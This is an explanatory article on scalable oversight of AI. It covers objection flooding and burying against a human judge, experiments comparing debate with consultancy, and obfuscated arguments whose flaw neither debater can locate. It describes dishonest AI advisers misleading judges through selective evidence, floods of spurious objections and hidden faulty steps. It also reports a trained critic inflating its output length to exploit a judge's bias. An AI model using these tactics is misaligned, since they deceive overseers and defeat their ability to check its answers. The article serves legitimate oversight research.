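# Objection flooding and the limited attention of a human judge of AI advisers

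## How an adviser rewarded for objecting can exhaust its judge

Objection flooding means raising more objections to an answer than the person who must decide on it can check. The problem arises in scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Several proposals in that field have one AI system criticise another's answer, so that a person with little time or expertise can weigh specific objections instead of judging the whole answer unaided. But the person still has to examine those objections, and a language model can write forty of them about as easily as four. Whether it writes that many depends largely on what its developers reward.

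Suppose a traveller asks an AI adviser to plan a trip that starts in ten days. This adviser, the proposer, recommends Bali and supplies flights, a hotel and an itinerary. A second adviser, the critic, earns a reward for pointing out what the proposer got wrong or left out. The traveller, who is the judge, has half an hour before the fares expire and needs about six minutes to look into each objection, so her attention budget is five objections.

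A decisive objection is one that should change her decision if it is true, such as the critic's warning that her new passport will not arrive before the flight. A marginal objection may be true but is too small to matter, such as the point that the beach fills up by noon. A spurious objection is false, such as the claim that the hotel has no air conditioning when it does.

### Debate and consultancy

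The example of Bali and the missing passport comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two advisers give their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which adviser gave the most true and useful information, and one adviser's win is the other's loss. In the example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. (That would be too late for a trip ten days away.) The traveller follows this one line of argument, rather than seeing a full list of considerations, until one side has no reply that could change her mind. The scheme assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any given setting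 as an empirical question.

Debate in this strict form leaves little room for flooding. An adviser loses if it abandons its line of argument for a new one, and it can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. Competitive debaters, by contrast, lose credit for any point they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspected that human judges might find it unintuitive for one flaw to decide the debate, and might go on believing an emotionally convincing point after a weaker one made alongside it had been refuted. These rules don't constrain a critic that may submit a whole list of objections at once.

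Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge questions the adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy with people in every role. The judges had to answer questions about a story they had not read, and the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This failure is the main reason to have an opponent, who also knows the evidence and gains by producing it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap when AIs advised human judges on claims about COVID-19. Accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0%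 after consultancy. Most of the gap came from judges with mainstream views. Among sceptical judges, it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

Forcing a consultant to defend an error half the time may make consultancy look worse than it could be. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, therefore let the proposer defend its own answer in both conditions and let the critic agree or disagree. They used AI judges on programming and logic problems. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where a measure of how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones rose by 7 to 16 points. In those pairings, the critic was better at this than the judge, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the judge verified much less once a critic had spoken, and the critic brought no benefit.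 The case for a critic is good, but it depends partly on the judge continuing to check claims, which a long list of objections makes difficult.

### Two ways to reward a critic

A developer could reward the critic either for each objection the judge upholds or for winning the verdict, which in the example means getting the traveller to reject the plan.

Rewarding an adviser for each objection has few precedents in this literature. Irving and colleagues sketched the closest one, a variant in which a new pair of advisers makes each pair of statements and the judge decides who won each exchange. They recognized that the judge would find this difficult. An amateur can tell who won a game of Go but will struggle to say which moves were mistakes, even with the whole game in front of her.

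Advisers are commonly rewarded according to the judge's verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge voted eight times on each mathematical solution. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Now suppose that objections cost the critic nothing and that it is paid a fee for each one that succeeds. An objection with a 5% chance of success is then worth 5% of the fee on average, and leaving it out is worth nothing. Suppose also that the critic has one sound objection, which the traveller upholds whenever she checks it, and any number of spurious ones that each have a 5% chance. It can expect 1.2 successes from a list of five objections, and 2.95 from a list of forty if she tries to read everything.

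Longer lists stop helping the critic if the traveller checks only five objections, picked at random. Weak objections then crowd out the critic's own strong one, and the expected number of successes from a list of forty drops to about 0.37, so the critic does best to stop at five. A critic has less reason to hold back when several critics share one judge, because each new objection then mostly displaces other critics' objections.

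When the verdict determines the critic's reward, its best strategy depends on whether it has a strong objection. If it has the passport objection and knows how strong it is, it does best to state that objection alone, where the traveller cannot miss it. If the plan is sound, silence is certain to lose, while any complaint the traveller might wrongly uphold offers some chance of winning. Irving and colleagues noticed that, in general, when only winning counts, a player who is behind gains from raising the variance of the game, as a losing Go player does by starting a large fight. They added that a losing adviser might helpfully search for a subtle argument that proves important, or it might mislead the judge. A graded score could discourage misleading arguments, but would require more information from the judge.

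Kenton and colleagues saw something close to this in training. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew substantially and it won on almost all prompts, which they attributed to the judge's bias towards longer text. Their judge was an AI model weaker than the advisers, and they report growth in length, not in the number of objections. The result shows that the reward can lead a critic to write much more when nothing limits its length, though a person might tire of the text long before being persuaded by it.

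The scoring rules in Michael and colleagues' experiment show who usually bears the cost of a long exchange. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's side, with no deduction for length. Michael and colleagues left the deduction out on purpose, since a debater who expected to lose could have saved points by arguing badly and losing sooner. A limit of 750 characters a turn kept the debaters brief instead.

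### Flooding and burying

Flooding can harm the judge in two ways. She may spend her half hour on marginal and spurious objections and never reach the objection about the passport. Or the number of objections may sway her verdict, because she cannot refute all forty, assumes that some must be right, and cancels a good trip.

In burying, the adviser has the opposite interest. It gains if the traveller accepts the plan, but a rule obliges it to disclose what it knows against the plan. It therefore gives the traveller a list of forty true items, with the passport twenty-third, between the depth of the pool and the price of laundry.

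The economist Petra Persson models both situations for firms and consumers in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (2017). In the part that corresponds to burying, a buyer will purchase a product unless she learns something unfavourable about it. Only one topic matters to her payoff, the number of irrelevant topics is unlimited, and she can study at most two topics. Without a legal duty to disclose, the seller raises no topics. When the law requires it to raise the relevant one, it adds irrelevant ones, without lying about any of them. As the cost of sending these approaches zero, their number keeps growing and the buyer's expected welfare falls. As a real example, Persson cites a Pew Health Group finding that the median disclosure statement for checking accounts at the ten largest American banks was 111 pages long.

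Her account of competing advisers is closer to flooding. Each adviser promotes a different product to a consumer, and proposals become steadily easier to send. The consumer benefits at first from the wider choice. Then advisers with poorer offers start sending proposals too, and average quality drops until the summaries are no longer worth reading and the consumer picks a proposal at random. Each adviser acts in its own interest and ignores how its message affects the attention left for the others. Because these advisers sell separate products rather than attack a single plan, the model supports the argument about objections only by analogy, but the same mechanism applies to several critics sharing one judge.

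A critic can also accidentally bury the one objection that mattered under its other objections. Both failures differ from an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a faulty step neither debater can locate. The traveller, by contrast, could settle the passport question in six minutes if she knew which of the forty items to look at.

### Five checks and forty objections

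Suppose the list contains forty objections, one of them decisive, and the traveller checks five at random. She has a 5/40, or 12.5%, chance of finding the decisive one. Seven times in eight she misses it and follows a bad plan, even though the objection was on her list.

Reading more of the objections doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judge can make mistakes when she checks them. Suppose she has a 5% chance of wrongly upholding each spurious objection she examines, and her errors are independent. The chance that she judges *n* spurious objections correctly is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that she wrongly upholds at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 23% for five objections and 87% for forty.

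| Objections checked | Chance of finding the single decisive objection among 40 | Chance of at least one false success if all 40 are spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 23% |
| 10 | 25% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 64% |
| 40 | 100% | 87% |

The two right-hand columns describe different lists, one attached to a bad plan and one to a sound plan, and the traveller does not know which she is holding. If she reads all forty objections, she is certain to catch the passport problem when there is one, but when there is none, she will usually accept at least one of the critic's spurious objections. To read all forty and keep the risk of a false success at 23%, she would have to cut her error rate per check from 5% to about 0.6%, while making eight times as many checks.

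She could require at least two upheld objections before rejecting a plan. With forty spurious objections, this rule lowers the critic's chance of getting the plan rejected from 87% to about 60%, which is still far too high. She would also accept a plan whose only real flaw was that it left out her passport, and would go to the airport without it.

These figures assume that the traveller chooses which objections to check at random, which may be too harsh. If she can tell from the wording which items look serious, she will beat 12.5%, unless an adviser trying to bury the passport item has worded it to look dull. The figures also assume that she always recognises the decisive objection when she checks it, and that she checks the fortieth objection as carefully as the first. Tiredness would make long lists worse than the table suggests. Finally, the figures assume that her errors are independent.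 If they all came from a single misunderstanding, the chance of any false success would stay at 5% however many objections she read, but when it happened she would uphold all of them. A false success stops the trip only if one upheld objection is enough to reject the plan, as it would be under the rule that one exposed flaw decides a debate.

Three remedies recur in practice and in the literature. An objection cap limits the number or length of the critic's objections. A per-objection cost charges the critic a fee, a deposit or part of its score for each one. Ranking has the critic list its objections in order of stated importance, so that the traveller can use her five checks on the ones at the top.

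## Experiments in which the judge sees only part of the evidence

Time limits the traveller's attention. An experimenter can limit a judge's attention directly, by hiding most of the evidence and letting the advisers reveal a fixed amount of it, such as six pixels of an image or 250 characters of a story. No adviser can then flood the judge with evidence. The experiment tests how well the judge decides from a small sample, usually picked by someone else. The judges were AI models in two experiments with images and one with invented countries, and people in the experiment with stories.

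### Revealing a digit one pixel at a time

Irving and colleagues included an early experiment of this kind in their 2018 proposal for debate. Two AI debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, a small neural network. This difference in what they could see stood in for the difference in understanding between advisers and a less capable judge. One debater named the true digit and the other named a false one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. The judge decided which of the two digits was more likely, and the debater who had named it won. Neither debater could falsify a pixel, but the liar could choose to reveal the most misleading ones.

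Irving and colleagues had trained the judge on pixels picked at random. With six random pixels it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%, so the judge did much better with four pixels from a debate than with six random ones.

Much of this gain came from making both debaters name their digit before revealing any pixels. In a variant without that rule, the liar won if the judge's best guess was any wrong digit. The honest debater's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A critic that can switch objections during the discussion has a similar freedom.

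The lies that succeeded were mostly about eights and nines. Irving and colleagues attribute this to another rule, which let the debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater facing a false claim of "eight" would want to show an empty spot where an eight has a stroke, but the rule didn't allow it. A limit on the kind of evidence can therefore exclude a decisive objection even when the judge has enough attention to consider it.

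They also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The debaters could talk to the judge and draw rectangles, but each could reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. Suppose Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If it isn't green, Bob can reveal a pixel there to expose her, and if he doesn't, he concedes the colour. Most claims about pixels therefore never need checking. Irving and colleagues concluded that the real limits were the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it. They played only informally and gave no figures, but they found it extremely difficult to lie against a debater who knew the game. The pixel limit would not stop a debater from flooding the judge with talk.

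### Four cells out of thirty-six

Random pixels are a weak baseline, because an adviser working alone would not pick its evidence at random. A 2026 version of the image experiment therefore compared debate with consultancy. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells and let an AI judge see four. They used sets of images showing handwritten digits, clothing, and photographs of animals and vehicles. They used each set in its original form and in an altered form without the simple statistical cues that distinguish one class of image from another.

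In consultancy, the proposer says what the image shows and picks all four cells. In a two-turn debate, the proposer picks two cells and the critic then picks the other two. In a four-turn debate, they take turns picking one cell at a time. The simplest scoring rule rewards the critic for lowering the judge's confidence in the proposer's answer, and the critic doesn't have to give an answer of its own.

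The experimenters also tried making the critic name an answer, so that criticism would carry some risk. This backfired when the critic had to name it before the cells were revealed. Both advisers often chose the same digit, which left neither with a reason to show the judge useful cells. A judge that saw the cells but not the advisers' answers was right only about 58% of the time, roughly as often as with random cells. Having the critic name its answer after all four cells were visible avoided most of this problem.

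An adviser picks its cells by trying combinations on the judge, and the more it tries, the better its choice will be. A protocol that allowed more attempts could look better for that reason alone. In the main comparison with trained judges, every protocol therefore had the same selection budget of 1,296 trials per image. The consultant tried 1,296 random sets of four cells. In two-turn debate, the proposer considered 36 pairs and the critic considered 36 replies to each. In four-turn debate, there were six options at each turn. In a separate run on the altered clothing images, raising the consultant's budget from 324 trials to 1,296 raised accuracy from 73.6% to 76.6%.

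The results depended heavily on how the experimenters trained the judge. One kind of judge learned from random cells and then stayed fixed, as in 2018. With this judge, the experimenters let the advisers search every possible choice of cells. On the altered clothing images, the proposer's answer was right 50.6% of the time in consultancy and 73.6% in four-turn debate. Across the six sets of images, accuracy was 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points higher in debate. A consultant that searched enough could find the rare combinations of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong answer. In debate, the critic's cells disrupted those combinations.

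But on the same clothing images, averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of four cells gave 72.5%, with no adviser selecting the cells. Debate beat this average by no more than 2.9 points on any set of images. The experimenters concluded that the critic mostly kept the proposer away from misleading evidence, rather than helping the judge reason. They doubted that averaging would work as well outside images, since random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it.

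The other kind of judge kept learning during the experiment, from the cells that the advisers chose and the correct label for each image. It also saw the proposer's answer. With this judge, debate lost its advantage. On the altered clothing images, the proposer was correct about 75% of the time in consultancy, 75 to 76% in two-turn debate and 65 to 68% in four-turn debate. On the original digits, the figures were 94%, 93 to 94% and 88 to 89%. The judge had learned to believe the proposer most of the time, but to give it a lower score when the cells showed that its answer was false. The experimenters found no clear reason why four turns did worse than two.

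The two groups of experimenters disagree about whether to train the judge. Irving and colleagues kept theirs fixed because training it alongside the debaters requires the correct answers, and oversight is supposed to work without them. The 2026 experimenters replied that the theory behind debate assumes a judge limited only in computing power, and that a fixed judge has other weaknesses a consultant can exploit. A human judge is probably somewhere between a fixed judge and a trained one, because she can learn to be suspicious of a consultant, but not from many thousands of corrected examples.

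When a program that knew the likely answer picked the four most helpful cells, the fixed judge identified the digit correctly 99.2% of the time, compared with 60.6% for random cells. In debate, a critic trying to make the judge doubt the answer picks two of the four cells, which leaves the proposer only two to support a correct answer. Marginal objections use up the traveller's half hour in a similar way, although the critic in this experiment cannot take more than half the cells.

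The judge also did better when it knew which adviser had revealed each cell. In two-turn debates about digits, a judge that could not see the proposer's answer was right 92.3% of the time with this information and 87.0% of the time when the experimenters shuffled it. The judge may simply have used the information to infer the proposer's answer.

These advisers could not use words. Letting them attach a one-bit symbol to each cell barely changed accuracy. The experimenters suggested that arguments may matter most to a judge that has the evidence but too little capacity to think it through.

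### A few questions to an oracle

In the image experiments, the advisers choose the evidence. In 2026, an independent researcher tested a setup in which the judge decides what to check instead, with AI models in every role.

The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, to write page-long descriptions of three invented continents, and generated 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its neighbour. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta, argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and both could read the description. There were three debates per question, 318 in all.

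The judge read the debate but not the description. Before deciding, it could put a limited number of yes/no questions to an oracle, another copy of the same Llama model with access to the description. The judge could ask only whether the description supported a particular assertion from the debate, and the oracle could also reply that the description did not address the assertion. One judge was as capable as the debaters, and the other, Llama 3 8B, was much weaker. The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

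| Questions allowed | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five questions than with none. The stronger judge gave about 6 wrong verdicts out of 318 with no questions and about 30 with two.

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without asking questions but wrongly when asking them, and found two main causes. The first was that the oracle sometimes answered no when the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one case the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention any dispute, so the oracle should have replied that the text did not address the point.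 Instead it answered no, which made the honest debater appear to be lying. Wrong answers of this kind led to about 60% of the stronger judge's new mistakes.

In other cases, the judge checked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and took the oracle's "yes" as a sign that the whole argument was sound. This accounted for about 80% of the weaker judge's new mistakes. The traveller could make the same error if she confirmed that the beach fills up by noon and then trusted the critic's other objections. The calculation of her chances with forty objections assumed that she would recognise the decisive one when she checked it, but these judges often learned whether a statement was true without understanding whether it mattered.

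The study is small. It used three invented continents, one family of models for the debaters and judges, and several debates on each question, which are not independent. The stronger judge was already right 98.1% of the time without any facts, so checks could lower its accuracy much more than they could raise it. At that rate, it would give fewer than one wrong verdict in 39 debates on average, so its perfect score with 20 questions does not show that 20 are better than none.

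The researcher thought the oracle's wrong denials reflected the experiment's design more than debate itself, but was more worried about judges trusting true but irrelevant statements. A collaborator has proposed on Manifund, a site where researchers seek funding, to repeat the test with a better oracle and stronger models, and acknowledges that the effect may turn out to be an artefact.

### Judges who could not read the story

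In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The evidence hidden from the judges was a set of science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and a consultant could write and quote twice as much. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. In each round of a debate or consultancy, quotations could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of a story of average length.

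Judges made more mistakes in consultancies than in debates, even though they saw more of the story. Consultancies revealed an average of 5.8% of it over 4.0 rounds, compared with 3.5% over 2.7 rounds in debates. Michael and colleagues suspected that a consultant has to quote a lot because the judge has no other reason to believe the consultant's claims. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even without a quotation, much as Alice's claim about the cat becomes more credible when Bob doesn't use his pixel to refute it.

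Selective quotation misled judges even when the quotations were genuine. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, often without the judge seeing the passage that would have settled the question. Adding an opposing debater reduced this problem but did not remove it. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had not made good use of important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, although a typical session ran to only about 1,000 words. These last two percentages come from roughly 25 debates, and a single mistake could have several causes. Still, it seems that a judge can overlook a decisive point even without a flood of objections.

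The advantage of debate in this experiment was modest (*p* = 0.04), and it depended on skilled debaters. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the human judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less new material and often repeated itself.

Later work with AI debaters was more favourable to debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported that human and AI judges who could not see the text answered more accurately with debate than with consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training models to win debates about long texts made AI judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not.

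Michael and colleagues also warned that on some questions, debaters who both play their best might make arguments too complex for the judge to understand, and the debate would end in stalemate. They hoped the judge would then at least report being unsure instead of confidently choosing the wrong answer. Their own judges give some reason to doubt this, since they were consistently overconfident when they put their confidence above 90%. A tighter limit on quotations wouldn't help, because a judge can see every relevant sentence and still be unable to follow the reasoning that connects them.

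### Who chooses what the judge sees

In most of these experiments, the judge lacks evidence that the advisers have. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate can then beat consultancy just by showing the judge hidden passages. In their own tests on programming and logic problems, the judge saw the whole task and the proposed answer, so the critic could help only by making the judge better at checking. A person deciding on an AI's plan may need both kinds of help, since she can often read the plan but may not know a fact that affects it, such as that her passport is late.

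There is some evidence that an opponent helps people even when no text is hidden. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The debaters knew more than the judges but had no private document, and they had instructions to keep each turn within 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. The error rate after debate was still high for a choice between two answers.

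A budget also leaves the advisers free to choose how they present what they reveal. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about detective stories they had not read. Adding jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early anchoring point to one side's case moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, although the story's evidence stayed the same. The researchers selected debates in which these changes had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in a typical debate.

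The choice of evidence matters more for the traveller. If she checked five of the forty items at random, she would usually miss the passport problem. Suppose instead that a new rule lets her advisers show her only five items in total. If the critic chooses all five and knows which objection is strongest, she is certain to see the passport problem. If the proposer chooses them and wants the trip to go ahead, she will never see it, even though all five items may be true. The rule prevents flooding, but an adviser that would have buried the passport problem among other items can now omit it.

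She could give the choice to someone with no stake in the verdict. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested something like this with AI judges that looked for errors in text written from a source. Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall (the share of real errors found) that they had with all of it. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered their recall by 2 to 5 points. But the most useful passages were those closest to the claims under review, and a filter that selects passages this way could easily miss an omission. For example, if an itinerary for Bali left out the need to apply for a passport, the filter could pass over the evidence about passports because nothing in the itinerary resembles it.

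Another option, proposed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), is to accept an answer only if it passes a fixed set of checks, each with a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. This leaves less room for persuasion, but someone still has to make sure the checks cover whatever could ruin the trip.

Dividing the five places between proposer and critic needs no neutral party. The traveller will see the passport objection if the critic controls at least one place, knows about the passport, recognises that it is decisive and gains when the traveller rejects a bad plan.

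## OpenAI's debates between people and the obfuscated-arguments problem

A critic can warn the traveller about her passport only if it has identified the passport as the problem. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI studied debates between people to see whether an honest debater could reliably expose a dishonest one. The team included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal. They found ways to stop a dishonest debater from dodging objections and wasting the judge's attention. But a dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose flaw neither side could find, and the team could not fix this by changing the rules.

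### Physics puzzles and lay judges

The debaters stood in for AI advisers that know more than their judge. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to get them right. Rules that reward a human expert for honesty might also work for training an AI.

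Two debaters who understood the physics argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended an answer that was clearly worse. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful use of concepts but little calculation. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the cube melts. (It stays the same, because the floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water and then melts into that weight of water.)

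The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They had first planned to test whether debate beat a baseline, such as the judge's accuracy after reading a single explanation. They dropped this plan partly because they wanted honesty to have a large and systematic advantage, and a small average gain would not show that.

Suitable judges were hard to find because workers hired online tended to rush and some reasoned poorly. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the screening test the team introduced in response. A judge had to answer all five questions on critical reasoning correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who were attentive but did not already know the physics.

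### Why free debate failed

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with few other rules. The results were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate.

The honest debater was supposed to win by steering the discussion towards the flaw in the other side's argument. In practice, the dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or complain that it was too vague to answer. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and added a new question. The judge soon lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides often repeated their most persuasive points.

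A more careful reader would not necessarily have done better, as Barnes said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a judge who knows no physics cannot tell which alleged mistake to investigate.

### One claim and one objection at a time

The team's answer was a structured debate. In every round, each debater writes an argument of two to four claims, and then each writes objections to the other's argument. A debater may raise any number of objections in a round, but together they must fit into 250 characters. The other debater concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection and the claim it attacks become the topic of the next round. The debate continues until it reaches the round limit or no challenged objections remain. The judge then decides who won the final round, and that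 debater wins the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The dishonest debater supports it partly by claiming that five of them are no greater than 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four. In the next round, the dishonest debater has to claim that there are two primes from 6 to 10, and the honest debater objects that there is only one. The judge can now settle the debate by checking only the five numbers from 6 to 10.

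This format protects the judge from flooding in two ways. The 250-character limit caps the objections, and the judge has to decide on only one of those that fit. An extra objection therefore adds very little work for the judge. But someone has to choose which objection goes forward, and the 2019 rules did not specify who. The team let the dishonest debater choose, to test the format in the worst case.

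A debater also had a reason to raise weak objections. Barnes and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from making any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The same incentive makes silence a bad choice for the traveller's critic when her plan is sound. This incentive also made it harder to tell the judge what to conclude when a debater conceded a claim or raised no objection to it.

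Breaking an argument into short pieces made ambiguity worse. In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble. The first step worked only with one meaning and the second only with the other, and the debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

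The remedy was cross-examination. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy's answer could not depend on which meaning had since become convenient. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's attention only if a debater quotes an answer. People cannot be copied, so the team used substitutes, such as letting debaters go back and replay a round when an answer surprised them.

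### Paying to choose the next topic

The judge is poorly equipped to choose the next topic, for the reason Barnes gave about the two physicists. The debaters usually know where the real mistakes are, but if the rules pick one of them at random to choose the topic, the dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever they are picked. The debate then loops and may never reach a statement simple enough for the judge to assess. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, since debates that always ended in a draw would be useless.

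Barnes and Christiano solved this with recursion payments. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one is willing, that debater gives up the points and chooses. If both are willing, one of them is picked at random. If neither is willing, the debate ends.

Suppose a debater gains 1 point for winning and loses 0.05 points for each choice. An honest debater who can see a mistake five rounds down loses 0.25 points reaching it, then wins and finishes 0.75 points ahead. A dishonest debater who keeps returning to the same question also loses 0.05 points each time, but never wins them back because the honest debater has made no mistake to find.

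This is an early form of per-objection cost, although the debater pays to have an objection examined rather than to raise it. The honest debater can afford the payments only if they know where the mistake is. If they know only that the argument is wrong, they have to pay for each guess about where the mistake is.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes met this difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction or other energy losses, it must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could use the difference to build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, under which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster at the same height. This seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe and that its water would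 go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't identify the faulty step.

She could have fallen back on the argument about the perpetual motion machine. But then the judge would have had to compare the strength of two whole arguments, and structured debate is meant to spare a layperson that task.

Barnes and Christiano called arguments of this kind obfuscated. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are faulty. A few faulty steps make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that a search is unlikely to find one of them. The honest debater can therefore say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes the same problem in terms of computing effort. The dishonest debater needs only a modest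 amount, but to win, the honest one must solve a problem that is practically impossible.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Tests can show that it is not prime, but finding the two factors is extremely hard. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any factors. The honest debater runs a test that says it does, and supports the test with a mathematical proof. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and makes two claims:

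1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than *X*.

At least one claim must be false, but *X* is chosen so that both debaters think either could be. The honest debater can only guess which claim is false, because a debater who could always tell which half contained a factor could keep halving the range until they found it, and so solve the factoring problem.

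More ordinary arguments can work in the same way. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The sub-claim should also support the answer strongly and sound like something an honest debater would say. The dishonest debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that the answer follows from it. The mistake is in the sub-claim if it is false, and otherwise in the step from it to the answer. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know which, and can defend each part by applying the recipe again.

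### A false conclusion from four claims

Formal logic shows how this hides the mistake. Let *F* be the false statement that the dishonest debater wants to prove. The expression *A* ⇒ *F* means "if *A*, then *F*", and it is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. The debater picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either side knows, and makes two claims:

1. *A*
2. *A* ⇒ *F*

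The reasoning is valid, because if both claims were true, *F* would be true. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the claims is false. The false claim is the second if *A* is true and the first if *A* is false.

When the honest debater asks for support, the dishonest debater picks two more statements, *B* and *C*, each with a 50% chance of being true. They defend the first claim with 1.1 and 1.2, and the second with 2.1 and 2.2:

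- 1.1: *B* ⇒ *A*
- 1.2: (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*
- 2.1: *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- 2.2: (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

Again the reasoning is valid, and exactly one of the four claims is false:

| The facts | The false claim |
|---|---|
| *A* is false, *B* is true | 1.1 |
| *A* is false, *B* is false | 1.2 |
| *A* is true, *C* is true | 2.1 |
| *A* is true, *C* is false | 2.2 |

In the third row, claims 1.1 and 1.2 are true because both end in *A*, which is true. Since *A* is true and *F* is false, *A* ⇒ *F* is false. Claim 2.1 is therefore false, because *C* is true and the statement it is supposed to imply is false. Claim 2.2 is true because the part before its main arrow is claim 2.1, which is false.

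If *A*, *B* and *C* are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an honest debater who guesses which branch to follow will reach the false one in about one debate in 1,024. In all the others, the judge checks the final claim and finds that the dishonest debater was right about it.

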